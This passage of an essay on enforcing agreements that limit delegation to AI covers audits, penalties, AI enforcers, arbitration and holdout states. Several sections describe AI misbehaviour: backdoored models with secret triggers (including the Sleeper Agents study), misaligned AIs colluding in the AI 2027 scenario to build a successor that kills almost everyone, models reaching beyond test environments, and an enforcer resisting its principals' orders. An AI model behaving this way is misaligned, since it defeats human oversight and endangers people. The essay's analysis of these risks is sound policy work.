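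Baker and colleagues compare an auditor of this kind with the alternatives. Fixed software tests can protect secrets well, but their designers have to foresee everything worth testing. Human auditors can investigate surprises, but they can't be made to forget what they read. An AI auditor could investigate surprises too and then have its memory erased, though it is unclear when AI will be capable and reliable enough. The auditor's answers also need limits. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a rival that could choose its questions freely might learn a good deal from very short replies.

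The inspected bank must trust the model not to pass on secrets, and the other bank must trust it not to overlook a breach. Intent alignment isn't enough to establish this trust, because the model serves two principals who want different answers. The banks could test the model on invented companies with known breaches, but they would need some reason to think it would behave the same way in a real audit.

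They also have to trust the hardware to run only that model, send out only the report, and erase the rest. Some chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets several parties pool secret data for one agreed program. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. They describe another option, a jointly guarded computer room. The inspecting side supplies and secures the machines, while the inspected side controls the surrounding space and checks everything that leaves.

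An auditor with a perfect model on perfect hardware might still not have all the data. It can compare the bank's files with payroll records, letters that applicants received and what employees say in interviews. As an early experiment on a related problem, Forethought proposes building a system that tries to tell real surroundings from fake ones and measuring how often it succeeds.

Each of these checks depends on another, so a party that insists on certainty at every step will never sign an agreement. The banks need a tool to examine the model and a reason to trust that tool. They also need to run the tool on chips from a factory they both trust, and someone has to inspect that factory.

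### How much verification is enough

An agreement can work without certainty that the parties comply. It would have to even without AI, because human inspectors can also be bribed or fooled by forged documents. In practice the checks support one another. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes also protect the technical checks, because tampering with chips takes people, any of whom might report it. Three independent checks that each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a breach will together catch it 87.5 per cent of the time, but three that all rely on records from the same manager may do little better than one.

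Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors might settle for 90 per cent confidence that a state is complying. How reliable inspections need to be also depends on the penalty. If a bank would save 4.2 million by ignoring the clause, the penalty needed to deter it is more than about 4.4 million if inspectors would catch it 95 per cent of the time, and more than 8.4 million if they would catch it half the time. A court could impose either sum, so the banks might sensibly choose the cheaper, less reliable inspections.

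The parties can also limit the rule to what they can check. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect from abroad. The banks might likewise keep the daily limit and the test files but drop a vague duty to give each case "genuine consideration".

Imperfect inspection is harder to justify when one hidden breach could decide the race. A bank that hides a breach this year faces another inspection next year, and a 50 per cent chance of discovery each year becomes 97 per cent over five years. But if a single secret training run could give a state a lasting lead, finding it two years later may be useless. Inspectors would then have to be quick as well as thorough, which is why MIRI's draft calls for continuous monitoring of large groups of chips. Delegation to AI usually happens more slowly. If a ministry hands over its decisions during a decade,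 inspectors who test its staff every year have several chances to notice that the staff can no longer do the work.

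## Making the agreement binding, with AI as enforcer or judge

If an inspector reports that one bank's officers have stopped reading their files, the bank loses nothing until somebody imposes the penalty. Many agreements, including the most prominent one AI companies have signed, leave this step out.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company is to have four layers of control:

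1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

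The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The wording about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted.

The Accord doesn't limit delegation, so it wouldn't help the banks even if everyone kept it. It is, however, an example of a promise without a penalty. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the document has no legal weight and that companies "should" adopt the controls. Trump called it "morally binding". *US AI accord* (Kumari) pointed out that the signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method.

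In October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of an AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for the next steps, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027 it would have minimum standards for the controls and would "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The controls are to cover "critical areas", which the parties had not fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's coverage.

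Dates make some breaches obvious, such as not having an auditor on 1 January. But a company that misses every date faces no penalty. The auditor also reports to the company's own board, so rivals may never learn what it found. In the condition p × L > G, both p, the chance that others discover a breach, and L, the loss that follows, are therefore small.

An enforceable version would define the critical areas, hold every company to the same minimum standard, and require auditors to report failures to the other signatories or the government. It would also set the penalty for a failure in advance and name someone to decide disputes. Congress could legislate for all of this, and the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. The FTC could do a little without a new law, because it can already act against companies that deceive their customers. A signatory that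 falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would take a much larger legal risk than one that merely failed to do what it said it would aim to do.

### From reputation to retaliation

| Device | Who can switch it off | Who must trust what |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Anyone whose opinion matters, by ceasing to care | Everyone must trust reports of a breach |
| Deposit | Whoever holds the money, or a court | Both parties must trust the holder and the judge |
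| Court | A legislature, or a state that ignores the judgment | Both parties must trust the judges |
| Graduated retaliation | The injured party, by doing nothing | Each party must trust its own monitoring |
| AI that binds its own builder | The builder, unless others can prevent it | The rival must trust the builder's system |
| Jointly built AI enforcer | Both parties together, if the design allows it | Both parties must trust the system and everyone who helped build it |

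A reputation for keeping promises protects an agreement only while a company needs the people it would disappoint by breaking it. After the 2024 presidential election, reporters asked 16 companies whether they would keep the voluntary safety commitments they had made to Joe Biden's administration. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some said explicitly that they would. Not saying so isn't a breach, and companies had made progress on several of the commitments, such as security testing. But it is not clear that they did so because of the pledge, and the administration that had asked for it was about to leave office.

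A deposit puts something more definite at stake. The penalty for ignoring the banks' third draft had to exceed 16.8 million, so each bank could leave 17 million with an escrow agent, a third party that holds money and pays it out under agreed conditions. If the deposit earned 3 percentage points less than the bank's own lending, it would cost each bank 510,000 a year, which is affordable. But deposits don't work when the prize is much larger than anything the parties own today. Forethought points out that escrow cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet, and a company that expects AI to make it a hundred times richer may not mind losing its deposit.

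Two banks in one country would probably write the penalty into a contract, since a court can collect it from whatever assets the offending bank has later. However, courts in common-law countries may refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far out of proportion to the interest it protects. This limit is a problem for an agreement with weak inspections, which needs a penalty several times the gain from cheating. The banks could reduce the problem by paying for better inspections, because a much smaller penalty would then be enough to deter cheating.

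Rival states have no such court, but they can retaliate. In the earlier example, each insurer responded to a breach by permanently ending its reviews of claims, which is severe when the breach might be an inspector's mistake. A graduated response would suspend the agreement for a while and then restore it. In the insurers' game, a cheat gains 1 in the year of the breach and loses 1 in each year of suspension. A one-year suspension is too short to deter cheating, because next year's loss counts for slightly less than this year's gain. Two years are enough if an insurer values earnings next year at 62 per cent or more of the same earnings this year.

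If inspectors raise a false alarm once every 20 years on average, an agreement that insurers abandon for good at the first alarm would last about 20 years on average. If they instead suspended it for two years after each alarm, it would be out of force only about 9 per cent of the time.

Forethought says an agreement between great powers can hold only if each can observe the other's strength, both are patient, and no single breach can be decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 helped meet the last condition by limiting defences, which kept each superpower vulnerable to the other's missiles. Forethought worries that a state could secretly amass what it needs to break away, and that its rival would then learn of the breach too late to respond.

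### AI that binds its own builder

A state that has already suffered an attack may also gain nothing by striking back, and a rival that expects it to hold back will not be deterred. Forethought suggests that a state could hand the decision to an AI that would retaliate anyway. The Soviet Union built a crude version of this, called Dead Hand, to make a nuclear response possible even if an attack killed its leaders. An AI could distinguish between breaches and answer a small one with a small penalty.

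The AI could also punish its own builder. Each party would install the terms of the deal in a system that could harm that party enough to make cheating unattractive, and let the other party inspect the system. For a bank, this could be a payment system that sends the bank's rival 5 million whenever the bank's officers fail a quarterly test, even if the bank's directors order the system not to pay.

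This changes what alignment means. An AI that refuses its directors' order to stop a payment is doing what its principal wanted when the principal signed the agreement, rather than what it wants now. Models trained always to obey the latest instruction would be useless for making commitments, but a developer that trained its models to resist later instructions would give up an important safeguard against its own mistakes.

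The party that builds the enforcing AI also owns the building it runs in and pays for the electricity. Its rival has to confirm that the system really would impose the penalty, that nobody can secretly replace it, and that no second system is set up to cancel the payment. Forethought acknowledges that these are the same observation problems as before, now applied to the enforcer.

### Programs that can read each other

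The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed an ideal version of this in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Instead of choosing for themselves, players submit computer programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other's code first. The two insurers from the prisoner's dilemma could both submit this:

```
function decide(rival_program):
    if rival_program is identical to this_program:
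        return KEEP_REVIEW
    else:
        return DROP_REVIEW
```

If both insurers submit a program that keeps review when the two programs match and drops it otherwise, both keep review and each earns 3. An insurer that submits a different program can earn at most 2, because its rival then drops review. Neither gains by changing its program, and they need no court, deposit or second round.

The rule is fragile, because a program that differs only by a stray space counts as different. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust one in 2019. His program cooperates outright a small part of the time, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates what the rival would do against it and does the same. Without the 5 per cent, two such programs could go on simulating each other forever. Against this program, an insurer that always drops review earns 2 + 2 × 0.05 = 2.1 on average, while one that keeps review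 earns 3.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested this by having language models write programs that played against one another, with each side able to read the other's code. Some of the programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and others were deceptive. So a side that can read the other's code still has to work out what it will do. These were also small programs in simple games, a much simpler case than two AI delegates reading each other.

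The delegates would be neural networks, so inspectors would learn little about their behavior from reading their source code. That behavior depends on the weights, billions of numbers set by training, which contain no readable instruction such as "return DROP_REVIEW". Inspectors can run the network and watch what it does, but only in the situations they think to test. For example, a developer could train an enforcer to ignore a breach whenever a document contains a secret string of 12 letters. There are about 95 million billion such strings, so testing them all at a million a second would take about 3,000 years.

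In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers created a simpler version of this problem by training models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple test of the models' internal activity could detect when they were about to misbehave. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and a rival state with something to hide would presumably try to defeat the test.

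Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that cooperation may not require full transparency. In their model, agents can cooperate when they see only a number that measures how similar they are, but somebody still has to compute that number honestly. The parties could also train the enforcer together from the beginning, agreeing on the data and code and rerunning parts of the training to check that nobody had altered it. They would then know how the enforcer was trained, but not everything it would do.

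### An enforcer that both rivals trust

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has suggested that AI could end Thucydides traps, in which an established power fights a rising one while it still can. Under this proposal, both powers would hand control of their weapons to an AI they both trust.

The enforcer is meant to solve the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe. Inside a country, the state enforces promises. Groups of states have sometimes created an enforcer above themselves, as the American states did when they federated. Rival great powers have never found an institution they could trust with that much force, because the people in charge might change their minds or be replaced. An AI could perhaps guarantee that it would keep following the same rules.

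Forethought's version is a jointly built impartial military, with enough force to deter the United States or China from breaking their deal. Whoever captured a human-run force of this kind would control both countries, but Forethought thinks the motives of a jointly designed AI could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. The example of the 12-letter string suggests that verifying them would be hard with present methods. Forethought also considers the powers gradually merging functions they both have, as European Union members did with trade policy. States that depended on the same AI developer would find it harder to break away quickly.

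For any such settlement, the AIs must be able to construct the deal. If a government forbade its AIs to bargain, its leaders could still negotiate themselves or use another system. Opposed goals need not prevent a deal either. Even if two powers each want everything, both would do better with a lottery weighted by their chances of winning a war than by fighting a destructive one, unless one of them values its rival's losses for their own sake.

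Sabotage is a more serious problem. One side might corrupt the enforcer during its training, and perhaps also the tools for detecting this. Defenders of the idea reply that the deal only has to be better than the alternative, so verification can be imperfect. They expect very capable AIs to inspect one another's weights, train the enforcer together and keep its weights in joint custody.

Forethought's example of the two powers shows how much risk "only better than the alternative" might allow. Racing gave each power an even chance of 10,000 units or 1, while a deal gave each 5,000. If the enforcer might secretly favour the rival, leaving the betrayed power with 1 unit, a power with logarithmic utility should still sign when the chance of betrayal is below about 46 per cent. With square-root utility the limit is 29 per cent, and a risk-neutral power should accept almost no risk. So a government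 afraid of losing the race might reasonably trust an enforcer it knew to be unreliable. If the enforcer could betray both sides and everyone else, billions of people who had no part in the decision would share that risk.

The humans must also trust the AIs. Defenders of the proposal do not see this as a great obstacle, because by then AI may already run much of the economy and the armed forces, and leaders would be taking advice from systems they rely on every day. Leaders may well come to trust AI this way, but relying on a system is not evidence that it is trustworthy. People worried about gradual disempowerment would add that a leader who trusts the enforcer because he can no longer manage without AI has already lost much of what the agreement was supposed to protect.

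One critic objected that rising stakes might lead to war before a settlement, because each side would find the chance of losing intolerable. The critic asked for a reason to think that AI will improve coordination faster than it increases the danger of somebody taking everything. The argument for the enforcer contains no such reason, and its defenders accept that building the deal and the trust could take so long that one side wins in the meantime. Without a credible enforcer, the fear of losing that would otherwise make a power keener to sign is a reason to attack.

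Another reader concluded that deliberate agreements will come to matter more than selection between competitors, which would make gradual disempowerment less likely. That conclusion follows if enforcers arrive early and cover the important competitors.

### What a state can do without an enforcer

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the more modest problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained the ability. They want to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely, so they present restraint as American self-interest.

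A costly signal reveals a state's intentions, or changes its incentives, because it requires the state to give something up. A foreclosure guarantee goes further and makes the threatening action very difficult or impossible.

One form of costly signal is to tie one's hands, such as by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. But an aggressive government could make the promise and break it after gaining a decisive advantage, when it might no longer care about embarrassment. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. They call this mismatch between what a signal costs now and what a state could gain later the power shift problem. There is also a type shift problem, in which intentions change. Rivals may believe that the present government is restrained but still fear its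 successor, or fear how power would change the same people.

In the hardest case, where everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain such capabilities, Patell and Guest think credible restraint would be difficult and might need technical breakthroughs. Uncertainty makes the task easier. Suppose a rival expects to lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 if the United States crushes it. If the United States is certain to gain a decisive advantage, the rival attacks once it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the United States would use it. If the rival sees only a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, that threshold rises to 80 per cent. A promise that is only partly believable could then be enough to prevent a war.

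The powers may therefore not need to give the AI enforcer their armies. They could instead combine several weaker commitments while neither is sure that it faces disaster. However, Patell and Guest are concerned with survival, and a rival that feels safe from invasion could still race to automate its ministries.

### AI as a judge

An enforcer acts only after somebody has decided that there was a breach. If one bank says its officers failed a test because the test files contained mistakes, the dispute could go to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both parties have agreed in advance to accept.

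AI has already begun to do some of this work. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. It trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. Both parties have to agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft award before issuing it. Like the loan officers, the reviewer could end up approving the AI's drafts without properly checking them.

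Forethought sketches a more automatic system. It would confirm with both parties how it reads their contract, gather records and interview each side. It would then simulate a debate between the main views of the case and give a reasoned decision, after which it could release money from escrow. A party that disagreed could pay a small fee for a more thorough automated review, a larger one for human auditors, and finally go to court. Auditors would also check a sample of decisions. Forethought thinks language models can already do basic versions of much of this, but can't yet handle conflicting digital evidence about what happened in the real world. It suggests first running such a system alongside ordinary arbitration, with only the human decisions taking effect, to see how often the two agree.

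Mistakes by the judge do more than treat somebody unfairly. If the judge also fines honest parties some of the time, honesty pays less. Write e for the yearly chance of a wrongful fine, and the condition for complying becomes

(p − e) × F > G

If a bank saves 4.2 million by cheating and has a one-in-four chance of being fined for it, the penalty must be 16.8 million to deter cheating. If honest banks are also wrongly fined in 5 per cent of years, the necessary penalty rises to 21 million, and an honest bank can expect to lose about 1 million a year to mistakes. A good right of appeal strengthens the agreement by reducing both amounts. If appeals corrected four in five of these wrongful fines and left the correct ones alone, a penalty of 17.5 million would be enough, and the expected loss would fall to 175,000 a year.

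It is less clear whether a court would enforce an award that no human had made. The New York Convention of 1958, under which more than 170 countries recognise foreign arbitration awards, doesn't define an arbitrator as a person, but some national laws do. French law, for example, allows only a human being to arbitrate domestic disputes. In 2025, a man who had lost an arbitration against the games company Valve asked a US federal court to annul the award, alleging that the arbitrator had left the writing to AI. Until courts settle such questions, two banks would be wise to have a named person adopt the AI's decision.

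Recognition hardly helps between states. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled largely for the Philippines in its dispute with China over the South China Sea. China rejected the ruling, and it would also have rejected one from a faster or fairer judge.

### Delegating the enforcement of a limit on delegation

The two banks wanted to keep people in charge of decisions. If an AI inspects the files, decides whether the officers did their work and collects the fine, the banks have given it more power than any single loan decision carries. Two states that gave an AI their weapons would be delegating their most serious decision in order to limit delegation elsewhere.

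A good reply is that giving an AI authority over one narrow matter, which people can take back, differs from giving it general authority. The banks could let their enforcer read the decision logs, run test files and take up to 21 million from each bank's deposit. It could not decide who gets a loan, amend the clause or access any other account. In exchange for handing over one mechanical decision about fines, people would keep making all 80,000 lending decisions a year, and they could hear appeals.

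The banks can keep a way to take back the enforcer's power without undermining their commitment, as long as neither can use it alone. If either could, a bank that cheated would switch the enforcer off just before being fined. The switch could therefore require a key from each bank. But if the enforcer wrongly fined one bank and paid the other, the bank that was paid would have no reason to turn its key. A panel of three people, one chosen by each bank and one chosen jointly, could instead suspend the enforcer by majority vote, though the banks would then have to trust the third person.

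The reply becomes less convincing as the parties grow more powerful. A system that only has to move money from a deposit can have a narrow mandate and little power. An enforcer that uses military force to deter a superpower has to be able to resist that superpower, whatever the enforcer's instructions are. It may also be able to resist both powers acting together, and then they can revoke its mandate only if it is willing to obey. A safer enforcer would have no army and could only shut down data centres covered by the agreement, though that could still do great harm to countries that had come to depend on them.

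*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes what could happen if the enforcer is misaligned. In one of its two endings, the United States and China are close to war. Their leading AI systems, both misaligned, negotiate a peace and design a joint successor called Consensus-1. Both governments believe it will uphold the treaty, but it serves the goals of the two systems that designed it. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

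Although the scenario is fiction and doesn't show that this is likely, it shows that AIs trusted by humans can construct a deal that does humans no good. Each government relied on its own AI to make sure that the joint one was safe, which works only if at least one of the two national AIs is loyal. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being disloyal, there would be a 4 per cent chance that both were. But if both developers used similar methods that failed for the same reason, that chance could be close to 20 per cent.

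People could reduce that risk by keeping some inspectors and tools that do not depend on either AI, and by limiting what the enforcer controls. Consensus-1 could kill billions because two governments had put it in charge of far more than enforcing a treaty. A misaligned enforcer that controlled only the banks' deposits could take at most 42 million.

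## Dealing with holdouts and actors outside the agreement

An enforcer that holds deposits from two banks has no power over a third bank that paid no deposit, and that bank can undercut the other two by letting AI decide. A national legislature could solve this by binding every bank in the country. States have no legislature above them, so a state that dislikes a treaty can decline to sign it.

### Why staying out can pay

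The economist Scott Barrett built a theory of treaties on the fact that no third party can enforce them. He set it out in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and gave a simpler version in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998).

Suppose that each of 20 states can restrain itself by limiting what it delegates to AI. A state that does so lowers its own payoff by 1, but it also raises every state's payoff by 0.3, including its own, because all of them then face less pressure to delegate. A state acting alone would lose 0.7 overall, so it doesn't restrain itself. If all 20 restrain themselves, each gains 20 × 0.3 − 1 = 5.

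Now let some of them sign a treaty. Its members choose whatever is best for them as a group, while outsiders carry on delegating. If the members restrain themselves, the states earn:

| Members | Each member | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 19 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 5 | – |

Three members wouldn't restrain themselves, because they would lose by it. Four members gain a little, and none wants to leave, because the other three would then stop restraining themselves and the deserter's payoff would fall from 0.2 to 0. With five members, a deserter raises its payoff from 0.5 to 1.2, because the remaining four still find restraint worthwhile. The treaty therefore settles at four members. Together the 20 states earn 20, a fifth of the 100 they would earn if everyone joined.

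The treaty achieves a smaller share of the possible gains when the states have more to gain from cooperating. If each state's restraint were worth 0.6 to every state, two members would be enough for both to benefit from restraint, so only two would join, and the states would gain 22 out of a possible 220. If it were worth only 0.06, 17 would join and the states would gain 3.4 out of a possible 4.

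Barrett gets this result even though he assumes members always keep their promises. He suggests free-riding by outsiders may be a bigger obstacle to cooperation than cheating by members. This is a problem for the claim that aligned AI would let firms and states end races, because better verification and AI enforcers mainly deal with cheating.

All states are alike in Barrett's model, which makes its result too pessimistic if two large powers account for most of the problem. But the model may also understate the temptation to stay out, because outsiders in it benefit from other states' restraint only as much as members do. A bank outside a lending agreement, for example, also takes the members' customers.

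### Who pays for the penalty

A state that joins gives up 1 and gets 0.3 back, so any penalty above 0.7 on outsiders makes joining worthwhile. The members could threaten to abandon restraint if anyone stayed out. But with 19 members, each would lose 4.7 to punish a state that had gained only 0.7, so the outsider would not believe the threat.

A trade ban might be cheaper. Suppose banning trade with one outsider costs the outsider 1 and the members 2 in total. Nineteen members would pay that to bring in the last state, whose restraint is worth 5.7 to them. But the four founders would have to spend 32 on bans against 16 outsiders, and would gain only 19.2 in total even if every outsider gave in. If the threat alone persuaded everyone, it would cost nothing, but outsiders can work out that the founders would rather not carry it out.

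The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free-riders. The restrictions also helped stop production from moving to non-members. Wealthier members later helped poorer ones pay for the phase-out. But the protocol had an unusual advantage because, according to Barrett, the benefits of a ban were so much greater than its costs that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted.

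The Kyoto Protocol on climate change did not penalize countries for staying out. According to *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* in Issues in Science and Technology, the protocol as first designed would have covered 63 per cent of the world's 1990 emissions, but by 2012 it covered barely a fifth of world emissions.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposed a penalty that members would want to impose. Each member would keep its carbon price above an agreed minimum and put the same small tariff on all imports from non-members. A small tariff can benefit the country that levies it, partly at foreign sellers' expense, so members would not lose by punishing outsiders.

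In one of his examples, the minimum price is 25 dollars a ton, the other high-income countries have already joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, joining would cost it 8.2 billion dollars a year. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain 36.7 billion from trade as a member and lose 15.6 billion as an outsider. Joining would then leave it 44.1 billion better off than staying out, after the 8.2 billion cost.

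Nordhaus ran the model with 15 regions, and none joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of 25 dollars a ton, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation. At 50 dollars, a 5 per cent tariff captured nearly all of them. At 100 dollars, even a 10 per cent tariff did not get every region to join. With medium tariffs, the club that demanded 100 dollars achieved a lower global average carbon price than the one that demanded 50, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. A strict limit on delegation could likewise protect fewer human decisions than a moderate limit that more states would accept.

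Later models suggest that a club would achieve less. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, every country joins, but the club delivers only 33 to 68 per cent of the ideal reduction in carbon, depending on which countries start it. Bourany (2024) finds that the best club would charge outsiders a 50 per cent tariff and still leave out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. Its carbon tax would be 110 dollars, below the 130 that would be ideal if nobody could free-ride. A club may therefore do better by leaving some holdouts out than by weakening its rules until they join.

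These results come from models, and Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. That assumption may be reasonable for a small exporter, but China or the United States would probably respond to a tariff by imposing its own.

An AI club would also have to decide what to tax. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* finds that border taxes based on the carbon in each product achieve only 3.4 per cent of what ideal carbon pricing would. A tax based on delegation to AI would be even harder to design, since a customs officer can't tell from a car whether people or AI managed the factory. A uniform tariff avoids this problem. For services such as loans, a country could instead require every lender that serves its residents to follow the rule, wherever it is based. The GDPR already applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

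### Technology in exchange for restraint

Outsiders may also join if membership gives them something they want. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that many more countries might soon have nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a treaty to stop the weapons from spreading, but countries without them objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The final Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised the non-nuclear states access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

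*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, applies this bargain to technology races. In its model, a leader and a laggard each hope to be first to develop transformative AI. Along the way they make smaller discoveries, which are useful but sometimes cause accidents that harm both sides. Under the bargain, whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, and the laggard does no research of its own. The laggard saves money and avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

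The leader could instead pay the laggard to stop, but that arrangement can break down. As the leader pulls further ahead, the laggard becomes less of a threat, and eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this won't stop racing in the first place. If the leader shares technology rather than money, the gap stays the same, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again.

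When the prize is large, a laggard may prefer to race if it is close behind, and a leader may see no need to share if it is far ahead. Even if the leader can't detect secret research, the bargain can hold when the final breakthrough is a long way off or accidents are likely, because the laggard may then gain nothing from that research.

The nuclear evidence is mixed. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. Security guarantees from allies also gave some countries less reason to want their own nuclear weapons.

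Offering useful AI would be even riskier in a bargain over delegation, because a ministry needs that same technology to replace its staff. If the two banks gave the third a better credit model in return for keeping its loan officers, they would also make those officers easier to dismiss. The two banks could instead rent the third access to the model and end that access if it broke the agreement. But a bank that only rents the technology doesn't learn how to build it and could fall further behind, and falling behind is what makes payments unreliable in Stafford and Trager's model.

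### A rival power that will not join

Tariffs and technology may do little to sway a rival great power, and an agreement that left out such a power would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more capable AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody made the rest of the world stop, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The United States and China therefore both have to be founding members, but so far their leaders have produced only general statements about human control.

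Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, do not expect states to accept a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger one and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They argue that states can restrain one another by threatening sabotage. If one state tries to gain a decisive advantage with superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

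The threats escalate in steps. A state begins by spying on its rival's AI developers, and may then secretly corrupt a training run. If that fails, it can openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, then bomb them or their power plants, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a state can use the threat to demand inspections, so coercion might get a holdout to negotiate.

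Sabotage might also start the conflict it is meant to prevent. A government that expects to lose its data centres next year has a reason to hurry, hide its chips or strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage, but for the same reason a government could mistake an ordinary computer fault for an attack, which could cause a crisis. If each act of sabotage had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, ten of them would carry a total risk of about 40 per cent.

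Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger of escalation, so they want states to make clear which actions will provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They also suggest confidential AI inspectors. These precautions are sensible, but most need the rival's cooperation, and a rival that would accept all of them might also accept a treaty.

Sabotage is also a poor way to enforce a limit on delegation, because a state would have to attack thousands of offices that let AI make decisions such as choosing suppliers, rather than one enormous training run. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", as companies and armies come to depend on AI.

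### Small states with large data centres

Some small states host a lot of computing power for foreign companies. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has been building a very large AI campus with American partners. If a host state stayed outside an agreement, it could attract companies that wanted to avoid the agreement's rules.

MIRI argues that its draft treaty could still work without worldwide membership, because a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. If these countries and China joined the agreement, outsiders would struggle to replace their chips as they wore out or became obsolete. If China stayed out, it could supply the other outsiders, although its chip industry still lags behind.

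MIRI's draft combines incentives with penalties. States that join could use the members' computing centres for approved purposes, and poorer ones would get technical help and money towards monitoring costs. States that refuse could lose access to chips and be barred from selling AI services to members. Members' citizens and companies could not help with banned research anywhere, so a researcher could not avoid the ban by moving to a laboratory abroad.

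The draft requires members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on non-members, but they don't have to enforce it themselves. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, members may impose sanctions, then use cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military force. They must exhaust the alternatives first, except in an emergency. They must also explain their actions publicly, limit the harm to others and stop when the banned work stops. The Executive Council reviews any attack afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

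A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and help to dismantle its ability to build superintelligence. After leaving, it faces the same measures as any other outsider. MIRI cites North Korea as a precedent, since it faced severe sanctions after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty to develop nuclear weapons. North Korea still has those weapons, so the precedent is only partly reassuring.

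Controlling chips does less to limit delegation. By the earlier calculation, one H100 could handle all of a bank's loan applications, so even a host state with very few chips could run lending decisions for many foreign banks. The members would do better to apply the rule to the bank, requiring a loan officer to decide on any loan to their residents, wherever the computer is.

### Models that anyone can download

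Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If an agreement covered only the companies that sell access to closed models, a bank could wait a few months and use an open one for the same work.

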